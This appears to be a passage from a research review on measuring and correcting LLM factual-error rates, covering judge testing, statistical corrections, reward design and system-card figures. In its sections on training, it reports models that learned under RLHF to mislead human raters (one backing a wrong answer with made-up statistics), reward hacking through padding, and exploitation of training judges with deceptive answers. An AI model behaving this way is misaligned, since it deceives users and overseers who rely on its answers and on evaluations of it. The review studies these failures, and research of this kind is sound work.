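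Experts might defer to a persuasive model, so the researchers told them that both the models and their own labels were sometimes wrong, and didn't tell them how good each model was. The table shows the results of the first of these rounds, with the published percentages converted to counts.

| Expert alone | Model | Expert after the dispute | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
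| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts didn't simply defer to the model. When its verdict contradicted a correct label, they kept the label in 19 of 23 cases. Accepting every verdict would have given them 72.7% accuracy instead of the 80.4% they reached. But these counts come from the weakest of the three models. A stronger model is wrong less often, though its mistakes may be better argued. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters a wrong verdict made them less accurate than giving them no help.

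The procedure can't correct mistakes that the expert and the model share, because only a disagreement starts a review. The two agreed on 80 sentences and were both wrong on 16, which was more than half of the 28 wrong labels left after the round. A later model can reopen such a case only if it reaches a different verdict.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the models. The experts returned to the same sentences several times, and no comparison group rechecked those sentences without a model. The experts might have caught some of the errors just by rechecking.

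The three extra rounds took only about a third of the experts' total time, as the number of sentences needing expert work fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and 182. In a replay of the data, reviewing a random three-quarters of the disputes gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 76.2% for reviewing a quarter.

Huang and colleagues plan to use models to settle most future disputes. Repeated updates could then bias the labels towards those models' reasoning. To guard against this, the researchers will keep using hidden test sentences and have experts review the labels again once updates have changed more than 5% of them.

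### Testing judges with altered answers

Three papers from 2026 apply similar methods to model judges. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with reference answers mostly from Wikipedia. For each question, a model wrote a correct paraphrase of the answer and four versions with increasing numbers of errors. In the last version, only about 20% of the facts were still correct.

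The graders had the reference answer when they scored each version. Some were judges that gave the whole answer one score, while others split it into claims and checked each one. The table shows how closely the scores followed the level of error, where −1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Grader | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B, whole answer | −0.62 | −0.70 |
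| Gemma 3 4B, whole answer | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole answer | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, claim by claim | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini, claim by claim | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Llama 3.3 did better when it only split the answer into claims and a small specialised model checked them. This supports claim-by-claim grading, though the test somewhat favours such graders because they count facts and the researchers made each version worse by changing more facts. The judges didn't have to name any errors, and a grader could rank the versions well overall while missing a single wrong date. The experiments date from 2025 and used open models of that time as judges.

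Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted errors less directly. They took questions with supporting passages and had a model change one important fact wherever it appeared in the passages. For example, basketball player Caitlin Clark's first professional season brought a 48% rise in league attendance, and the model changed this figure to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then wrote answers from the altered passages, so the errors appeared in ordinary sentences that these models had written themselves.

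The same three models judged every answer against the original passages. On the 275 questions that passed all the quality checks, the judges flagged 83% of the answers that had adopted the false fact (1,139 of 1,371, counting each answer once per judge). This rate ranged from 78% to 91% across the nine pairings of judge and answering model.

These judges also had to quote the wrong claim and identify the passage that contradicted it. When they flagged an error, they pointed to one of the altered passages 94% to 98.5% of the time, so most of their flags were about the planted error rather than an unrelated problem. The quoted claim contained the exact false value less often, in 71% to 84% of cases, because the judges often paraphrased it.

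Judges also caught errors in their own model's answers about as often as other models did when judging the same answers. The difference was half a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more of their own wrong answers, but mainly when they had no expert reference. A judge given the original passages has much less opportunity to repeat its own mistake.

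False alarms were harder to measure. The judges flagged 209 answers that had avoided the planted error. One person reviewed 25 of these and found that 22 contained a different real error, two were mislabeled, and one was unclear. A planted-error test can therefore understate a judge's specificity if nobody has checked the rest of the text for other errors.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), judges instead chose the better of two answers with no source to consult. GPT-4o wrote a correct explanation for each of 2,092 questions and then a version with one planted flaw. Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures, so the researchers also built a harder set of 139 pairs. The table shows how often five of the judges chose the correct answer in the harder set, where guessing would give 50%.

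| Judge | All flaws | Invented facts | Omitted qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

GPT-4o mini preferred the answer with the invented fact almost three-quarters of the time, perhaps because the extra detail made it look more informative. Only 39 pairs had invented facts and 30 had omissions, so small differences between judges mean little. All seven judges are older models, but the contrast between the last two columns is a good reason to report sensitivity separately for each kind of error.

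A judge can pick the right answer without finding the flaw in the other one. Li and colleagues asked for a short reason with each choice, and another model checked whether the reason identified the flaw. On a different set of hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a reason that identified the flaw for 86% of its correct choices, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 44%. These figures are too uncertain to rank the judges (the margins of error are 57–100% and 11–78%). Even so, a pairwise score shouldn't count as sensitivity unless the judge also identifies the error.

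### How closely do planted errors resemble natural ones?

The choice of model used to plant errors can change the result considerably. When Li and colleagues used a Claude model instead of GPT-4o to plant the flaws, the judges' accuracy was up to 40 points lower, even though the two sets of flaws were rated similarly subtle. The ranking of the judges stayed much the same on four of the five measures they could compare. Planted errors are therefore better for choosing between graders than for estimating how many natural errors a grader will catch.

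Gharsallah and colleagues compared their model's altered answers with versions written by a human expert. Two evaluators saw both without knowing which was which, and in 82.5% of 80 pairs there was no clear preference. But the evaluators agreed with each other little more than by chance, with a kappa of 0.11. The human errors were also deliberate, so the comparison doesn't show that either kind resembles a model's unintentional mistakes.

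The planted errors in the expert study came from a list of real failures, and when the researchers later revealed them, the experts accepted 99.3% of the test labels. This is good evidence that the sentences were wrong in realistic ways, but weaker evidence that they were as hard to catch as natural errors. Changing a figure in a cited sentence leaves a source that contradicts the new figure, whereas a wholly invented finding may have no source. The experts also saw an unusually high share of errors, with about 41% of sentences unsupported. Someone who keeps finding errors may check more carefully than someone reading an answer that is nearly all correct.

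Natural errors are also hard to use because nobody has a complete list of them. Other researchers have built tests from withdrawn papers, but Xi and colleagues point out that the withdrawal notes are often vague about what was wrong. A tester could use both methods, planting errors in some answers and having specialists check a random sample of unaltered ones for much longer than usual. If the grader caught a similar share of the errors in both sets, planted errors would be a reasonable substitute for natural ones.

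### Correcting a measured error rate

Once developers have tested how often a grader is wrong, they can correct the error rate the grader reports. Suppose a grader with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 10,000 claims, of which 1% are false. It flags 60 of the 100 false claims and 495 of the 9,900 true ones. The reported error rate is 5.55%, more than five times the true rate, and 89% of the flags are false alarms.

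Rearranging the earlier formula, where x is the true share of errors and y the share that the grader reports, gives:

y = (1 − specificity) + x × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for x gives the correction:

x = (y + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.0555 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0055 / 0.55, or 1%. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

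The correction recovers the true rate only if the sensitivity and specificity are right. The table shows the corrected rates for the same reported rate of 5.55% with slightly different values of sensitivity and specificity.

| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 95% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 95% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 94% | −0.8% |
| 60% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
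| 60% | 95.5% | 1.9% |

A ten-point mistake in sensitivity barely matters here, but a half-point mistake in specificity moves the estimated error rate from 1% to 0.1% or 1.9%. A slightly larger one can make the estimate negative, which is impossible. Measuring specificity to within half a point would take about 7,300 claims known to be true. So when errors are rare, a tester needs many correct claims as well as planted errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false alarms also dominate the measured rate when models label posts for rare violations of a platform's rules.

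A grader with low sensitivity can make errors look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that caught only about 20% of known problems. If such a judge never raised a false alarm, a reported rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. A reported rate of 0% would stay at 0% after correction, but the paper argues that such a result can't put any limit on the true rate without separate human checks.

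The paper measured sensitivity by patterns of failure, so a judge that recognises one pattern in five may miss every example of the other four. It could therefore flag none of 50 errors, whereas a judge with an independent 20% chance of detecting each error would almost certainly flag at least one. The paper also warns against applying a sensitivity measured on patterns to a rate counted in turns of conversation. Similarly, a sensitivity measured on single claims shouldn't be used to correct the share of whole answers with errors.

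### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

A corrected rate needs a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in the test of the grader as well as in the claims it checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula. Let s and c be the grader's sensitivity and specificity, measured on F false and T true claims, and let n be the number of claims in the main evaluation. The variance of the corrected error rate is approximately:

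[y(1 − y)/n + x² × s(1 − s)/F + (1 − x)² × c(1 − c)/T] / (s + c − 1)²

The margin of error for a 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of this. The full method also adjusts each count slightly, which helps when samples are small. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never did.

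Suppose the grader from the earlier example has checked 10,000 claims, and its sensitivity was estimated from 100 false claims and its specificity from 400 true ones. The corrected error rate is 1%, with a margin of 3.9 percentage points. More than 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. With an error rate this low, most of those labels should go to true claims.

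Another way to find the interval is to recalculate the rate many times on resampled data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that decided whether pairs of review comments made similar points. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers resampled the 82 papers under review, drew new values for the model's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Comments on the same paper tend to be alike, as claims in the same answer do, and resampling whole papers accounts for this.

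In prediction-powered inference, a newer method, people label a random sample of the claims, and the developer subtracts the judge's average mistake on that sample from the rate it reports overall. The method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the judge flags 5.6% of all the claims. On the labelled sample, it flags 5.8% while people flag 1.2%. The judge overstates the rate by 4.6 points, so the corrected rate is 1.0%. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with enough data this approach gives narrower intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

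The table compares the methods on the running example, with a true error rate of 1% and 500 labelled claims. The margins are approximate, because a random sample of 500 would contain only about five errors.

| Method | Labelled claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 100 false, 400 true | 3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 500 at random | 2.0 points |
| PPI++ | 500 at random | 0.85 points |
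| Human labels alone | 500 at random | 0.87 points |

In this case, the judge's 10,000 verdicts add almost nothing to the 500 human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found something similar with votes between chatbots, where none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. A judge helps more when it is more accurate and when errors are more common. On an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help.

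All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct. If people catch only 53% of errors, as the experts in Huang and colleagues' study may have done, a true rate of 1% will be measured as about 0.5%, and the interval will be narrow but wrong. A small set of very careful labels may therefore be more useful than a large set of quick ones.

Planted errors also affect the choice of statistical method. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the material, so a test set full of planted errors won't work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when the test set contains a different share of errors from the main evaluation. But the correction assumes that the grader catches planted and natural errors equally often, and the results with different error-planting models make that doubtful. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly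 Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method, constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the values that best explain the data within set limits.

Comparing two models is riskier still if the grader catches one model's errors more often than the other's. Suppose 8% of Model A's claims and 12% of Model B's are wrong, but B sounds more assertive, so the grader catches only 30% of its errors compared with 60% of A's. If the grader also wrongly flags 5% of correct claims (a specificity of 95%), it flags 9.4% of A's claims and 8.0% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's sensitivity of 60% gives estimated error rates of 8.0% for A and 5.5% for B, which widens B's apparent lead even though B is less accurate.

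*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, using multiple-choice questions answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 when it graded Gemma's answers and 0.38 when it graded Qwen's. In one comparison that used the same set of labels for both models, the correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

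Fiedler recommends measuring this quantity separately for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval. If the two values clearly differ, the models shouldn't share a correction. If the values look similar, a shared correction may be reasonable, but even a small remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead when their scores are close.

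## What happens when models are trained on these grades?

Developers also use grades to train models. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes answers more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it.

Suppose two biographies of Odile Marrack differ only in her birth year: one gives the correct year, 1889, and the other gives 1894. If the grader doesn't detect the error, both get the same reward, so training doesn't discourage it. If a third biography leaves the year out and the grader gives specific answers higher scores, training will favour an invented year over an omission.

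Suppose the grader gives one point for each claim it passes. On average, a true claim scores the grader's specificity, and a false one scores 1 minus its sensitivity. The difference is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the same factor that shrinks the gap between two models' reported error rates. With 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true claim scores 0.95 on average and a false one 0.40. The grader's random mistakes therefore weaken the incentive to be accurate but don't reverse it.

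*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. That is plausible when the grader makes random mistakes, but not when it never catches a certain kind of error.

### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. To imitate how people check code, the researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests.

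People with relevant experience then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, public votes between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
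| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The answers were hardly more correct than before training. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward persuasive arguments but couldn't identify correct ones. The training code also cut the passages so short that they no longer contained enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When they reran one of the question-answering experiments with a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Accuracy stayed near chance when they used the newer model without the full passages.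 They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original authors. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that people short of time can't check a long article either.

The critique is a good reason not to treat an 18- to 24-point rise as the normal effect of RLHF. But the original experiment still shows what training on a blind judge can do, because its reward model never saw the passage. The rerun suggests that the same kind of training can improve accuracy when both the reward model and the answering model have the evidence.

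*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and accuracy can diverge. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also made unverified claims more common. Unverified claims aren't necessarily false, so this result doesn't show how much the error rate changed.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model on a judge's ratings of overall quality, from 0 to 10. The share of unsupported claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1, so training on that judge's ratings would do little to prevent the error.

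### Rewarding the share of supported claims

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* instead bases the reward on a faster version of VeriScore, which checks each claim against search results. If an answer makes T claims and F of them are supported, the reward is:

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

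The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of these terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward | Unsupported claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.3% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
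| Precision and detail | 25.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 31.9% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 32.9% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 33.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone greatly reduced unsupported claims but made the answers less useful. According to the paper, such a reward can make answers shorter, though here the number of supported claims rose. The extra 1 in the reward's denominator may have helped, because an answer with one claim, if correct, gets only 1/2, while an answer with ten claims, all correct, gets 10/11.

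The main problem was relevance. In an early experiment, the researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate above 50% while keeping most of the gain in precision.

Independent support for these gains is weaker. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including this one. With this method, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used a tenth of the original training, so this isn't a full test of the method. When they trained the same base model with each of the five methods, none substantially improved factuality on the same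 tests.

They also found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written after training with this reward. Because the reward rises with the number of such claims, they call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. But the share was between 36% and 46% for every method that produced long answers. So although padding can raise the reward, these figures don't show that the reward caused the padding.

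### Rewarding only answers with no detected error

The binary retrieval-augmented reward from Chen and colleagues applies the strict rule. A model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages and gives:

- 1 if it finds no contradiction
- 0 if it finds any

Training maximises this reward minus β × D, where D measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. The weight β controls how strongly training discourages such changes.

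The table compares three rewards for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a test in which a model judge compares answers for overall quality.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality rating | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction found | 37.5% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the strict reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). So the model mostly dropped claims that the evidence didn't support. But when β was too low, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contain anything to contradict.

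This comparison may be unfair to the averaging reward, because Chen and colleagues describe that reward as VeriScore alone, without the relevance term that had prevented the loss of quality in the earlier work. *Only Say What You Know* tested both kinds of reward on four models and found almost no difference between the two rewards. On Qwen3-8B, the VeriScore F1 was 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the averaging reward and 65.8 with the strict one. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the averaging reward and 68.1 with the strict one. F1 combines precision with coverage, so the strict reward could still have produced fewer errors. Both rewards were baselines for the paper's own method and may have been tuned less.

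That method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write the answer mainly from the reliable steps. It scored 69.1 on Qwen3-8B and 71.8 on Llama-3.1-8B, higher than either reward did. This suggests that it helps to teach a model which details to doubt, as well as to penalise the finished answer.

The strict reward also depends on what counts as an error. Chen and colleagues' grader fails an answer only if it finds a contradiction, so an invented handbook by Marrack would probably pass. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires reference material to support every claim, which would catch the handbook. But that rule also penalises true claims that the grader can't confirm. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97%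 of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on such verdicts could teach a model to leave out true but obscure facts.

### What a model learns to do with a doubtful detail

The table shows the scores that several versions of the Marrack biography would get if the grader made no mistakes. The averaging reward here is F / (T + 1), without the terms for detail and relevance.

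| Version | Averaging reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original, two errors in ten claims | 0.73 | 0 |
| Wrong birth year left out | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both wrong details left out | 0.89 | 1 |
| Both details corrected | 0.91 | 1 |
| Original plus ten trivial true claims | 0.86 | 0 |
| Only "She was a hydraulic engineer" | 0.50 | 1 |

Padding therefore pays under the averaging reward, and saying almost nothing pays under the strict one.

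Suppose the model could add a birth year that has a chance p of being right. Under the averaging reward, adding it changes the expected score from F / (T + 1) to (F + p) / (T + 2), which is an increase whenever p is greater than F / (T + 1). That threshold is 8/10, or 80%, for the biography without a birth year. It would be 40% for an answer with half as many supported claims and the same total. The averaging reward therefore encourages more guessing in answers that are already inaccurate.

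Let Q be the chance that the rest of the answer passes. If errors are independent, adding the year changes the expected strict reward from Q to Q × p, which is lower unless the year is certain to be right. This reward favours leaving out any doubtful detail, and only the penalty for changing the model's behaviour discourages leaving out too much. But if the answer already contains an error that the grader will catch, Q is zero and further errors don't lower the reward. If every answer to a prompt fails, they all get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one with the fewest errors.

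*Think Through Uncertainty* uses a reward that avoids both problems. Each correct claim scores 1 − ε and each wrong one scores −ε, where ε is a fixed deduction per claim. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right is above ε, however accurate the rest of the answer is. This applies the penalty rule to each claim, so setting ε to 0.75 gives a 75% threshold. For long answers, it seems a better incentive than the other two rewards, but it still needs a relevance check because trivial true claims also score points.

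Hedges need a separate rule so that a model doesn't learn to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, limits the number of hedges based on the description's length. Each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. This discourages blanket hedging, but it doesn't check whether the model hedges the doubtful claims.

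### Why a different judge should report the result

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the training judge catches 60 of them. If training removes exactly those 60, the judge will find no errors, although 40 remain. The judge's sensitivity on this model's answers has fallen from 60% to zero, so the sensitivity measured before training can't be used to correct the new error count.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini to decide which rubric points each answer met. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the points the model had just begun to get credit for. On medical questions, the share of these points that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising,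 while the other three judges' scores levelled off.

With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers overall. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, and the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including information. Replacing the judge while keeping the same rubric would not have revealed this.

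Scores from a judge in the same model family as the training judge may also understate the damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models for medical consultations and found that coverage rose by five points while appropriateness fell by 28. Scores from a judge in the training judge's family also showed a loss, but a smaller one.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) monitors this by grading the same answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant difference in harshness doesn't change the gap between their scores, but if the training judge's scores rise while the other's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge.

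Even a judge from another developer can share the same weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a small Qwen judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The model learned to write deceptive answers that also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers above Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

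The test should therefore use a different method from training, as well as a different model. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used different models for training and testing, but relied on VeriScore for both. Chen and colleagues graded whole answers for contradictions in training and measured the share of supported claims in testing, so their model is less likely to have merely learned to satisfy one procedure. People should still check a random sample of the trained model's claims against good sources, since the model may have learned to make errors that both automatic graders miss.

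## How far can published error rates be compared?

Developers publish error rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Rates with the same name can measure different things. In OpenAI's system cards, for example, the rates for GPT-5 Thinking range from 0.7% to 40%.

### OpenAI's judge and how people checked it

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports factual error rates in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The models could search the web and answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A model judge, also with web access, checked the answers for major and minor factual errors. The claim-level rate counts claims with either kind of error, while the response-level rate counts only answers with at least one major error.

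| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main, a faster model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

At about 7.5 claims per answer, GPT-5 Thinking made about 34 wrong claims per 100 answers. The share of answers with an error of any kind could therefore be anywhere from 4.8%, if all the wrong claims fell in the answers with major errors, to 34%, if each was in a different answer. The true figure within that range can't be determined from either published rate.

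To check the judge, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the judge had extracted. They agreed with the judge on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people had, which it took as a reason to trust the judge.

Like the review of SAFE, this one covered only cases where the judge and the people disagreed, so it can't show how many errors both missed. It also left out errors in claims that the judge never extracted.

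The 75% agreement is hard to reconcile with a random sample of these claims. The judge flagged 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims, so even if people had cleared all of them, that would explain only about half of a 25% disagreement. The rest would have to be claims that people flagged and the judge passed. That doesn't fit a judge that finds more errors than people do, unless many of the people's flags were false alarms. More likely, the sample contained an unusually high share of suspected errors, which would make the 75% a poor measure of how well the judge does on ordinary claims.

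### Two rates for the same answers

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, defines the two rates in the same way and shows them in charts. The news site Aigazine gives these figures.

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

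The 0.8% is consistent with the card's text, which reports an error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search in each of five fields, including law, finance and news.

The two GPT-5.2 figures, 5.8% of answers with a major error and 0.8% of claims wrong, describe the same answers. Each answer with a major error contains at least one wrong claim, so 100 answers contain at least 5.8 wrong claims on average. If 0.8% of all claims are wrong, those 100 answers contain at least 5.8 / 0.008 = 725 claims, or about seven each. The average would be higher if any answers contained minor errors or more than one error.

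People who repeat a figure can easily leave out its unit. Samaa TV reported GPT-5.2 Thinking's "hallucination rate" as 10.9% on average and 5.8% with web access, without explaining that 5.8% is a share of answers. A reader could conclude that about one claim in 17 is wrong, when the claim-level figure is one in 125.

Between the August and December cards, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. If its December answers still had about 7.5 claims each, 100 of them would contain only about eight wrong claims, and nearly all of those would have to be major errors in separate answers to produce the 7.3% rate. If the answers had grown to 30 claims each, 100 of them would contain about 33 wrong claims, about as many as in August.

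Longer answers are therefore one possible explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* describes a test with search on and reasoning effort at its maximum, which might have made answers longer. The prompts, the judge or the line between major and minor errors may also have changed, and OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models. Whatever the cause, the drop from 4.5% for GPT-5 Thinking to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking reflects a change of test as well as a change of model. Within the December figures alone, the rate falls from 1.1% to 0.8%.

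In the December card, the separate rate for deception in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The monitors check the model's reasoning as well as its answer, looking for invented facts and citations, false reports about tools, and answers that sound more confident than the reasoning behind them. This rate comes closer to measuring honesty than the factual error rates do.

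### Conversations that users flagged

In 2026 OpenAI began reporting results on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in such conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August card for two models, Sol and Luna, used three sets of prompts: fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, user-flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge with web access again produced a claim-level and a response-level rate. The response-level rate now counted answers with any factual error, so it isn't comparable with the GPT-5.2 figure, which counted only answers with major ones. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and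 about 30% lower on the other two.

Compounding the reductions for GPT-5.5 Instant and Sol would suggest that errors on flagged conversations fell by about 75% in a few months. That holds only if both tests used the same conversations and counted errors the same way. A relative reduction also doesn't show how common errors still are. Going from 50% to 20% is a 60% cut, and so is going from 1% to 0.4%.

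OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only conversations in which a user flagged an error. It measures whether the new answer contains any error and, separately, whether it repeats the flagged one. Suppose a user flagged an answer that gave Odile Marrack's birth year as 1894 instead of 1889. A new answer that gave 1891 would fail the first measure but pass the second.

OpenAI describes Astra as making "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the clearest gains at the fastest settings. It reports similar improvements for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna over their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI charts the error rates in the card and warns that they are much higher than in ordinary use because it tested the models on conversations where models tend to make errors.

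Users flag only the errors they notice. Someone who knows Marrack's family might object to "1894", but most readers would accept it. A test built from user flags therefore covers noticeable errors well but may contain few of the plausible wrong details that are hardest to catch.

The choice of conversations can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different facts. If the test uses conversations flagged by the old model's users, it contains mostly facts that the old model gets wrong, so the new model will do better. Adding randomly chosen conversations would show how much of the gain comes from this selection.

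Shorter answers can lower the first measure too, because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. On HealthBench, a set of health questions in the same card, GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's. If a model gets 2% of claims wrong and errors are independent, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 11 lowers the chance of any error from 33% to 20% without making the model more accurate. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, and a similar adjustment would make the factuality results easier to interpret. Astra's answers on HealthBench were about as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so length is less likely to explain its factuality results.

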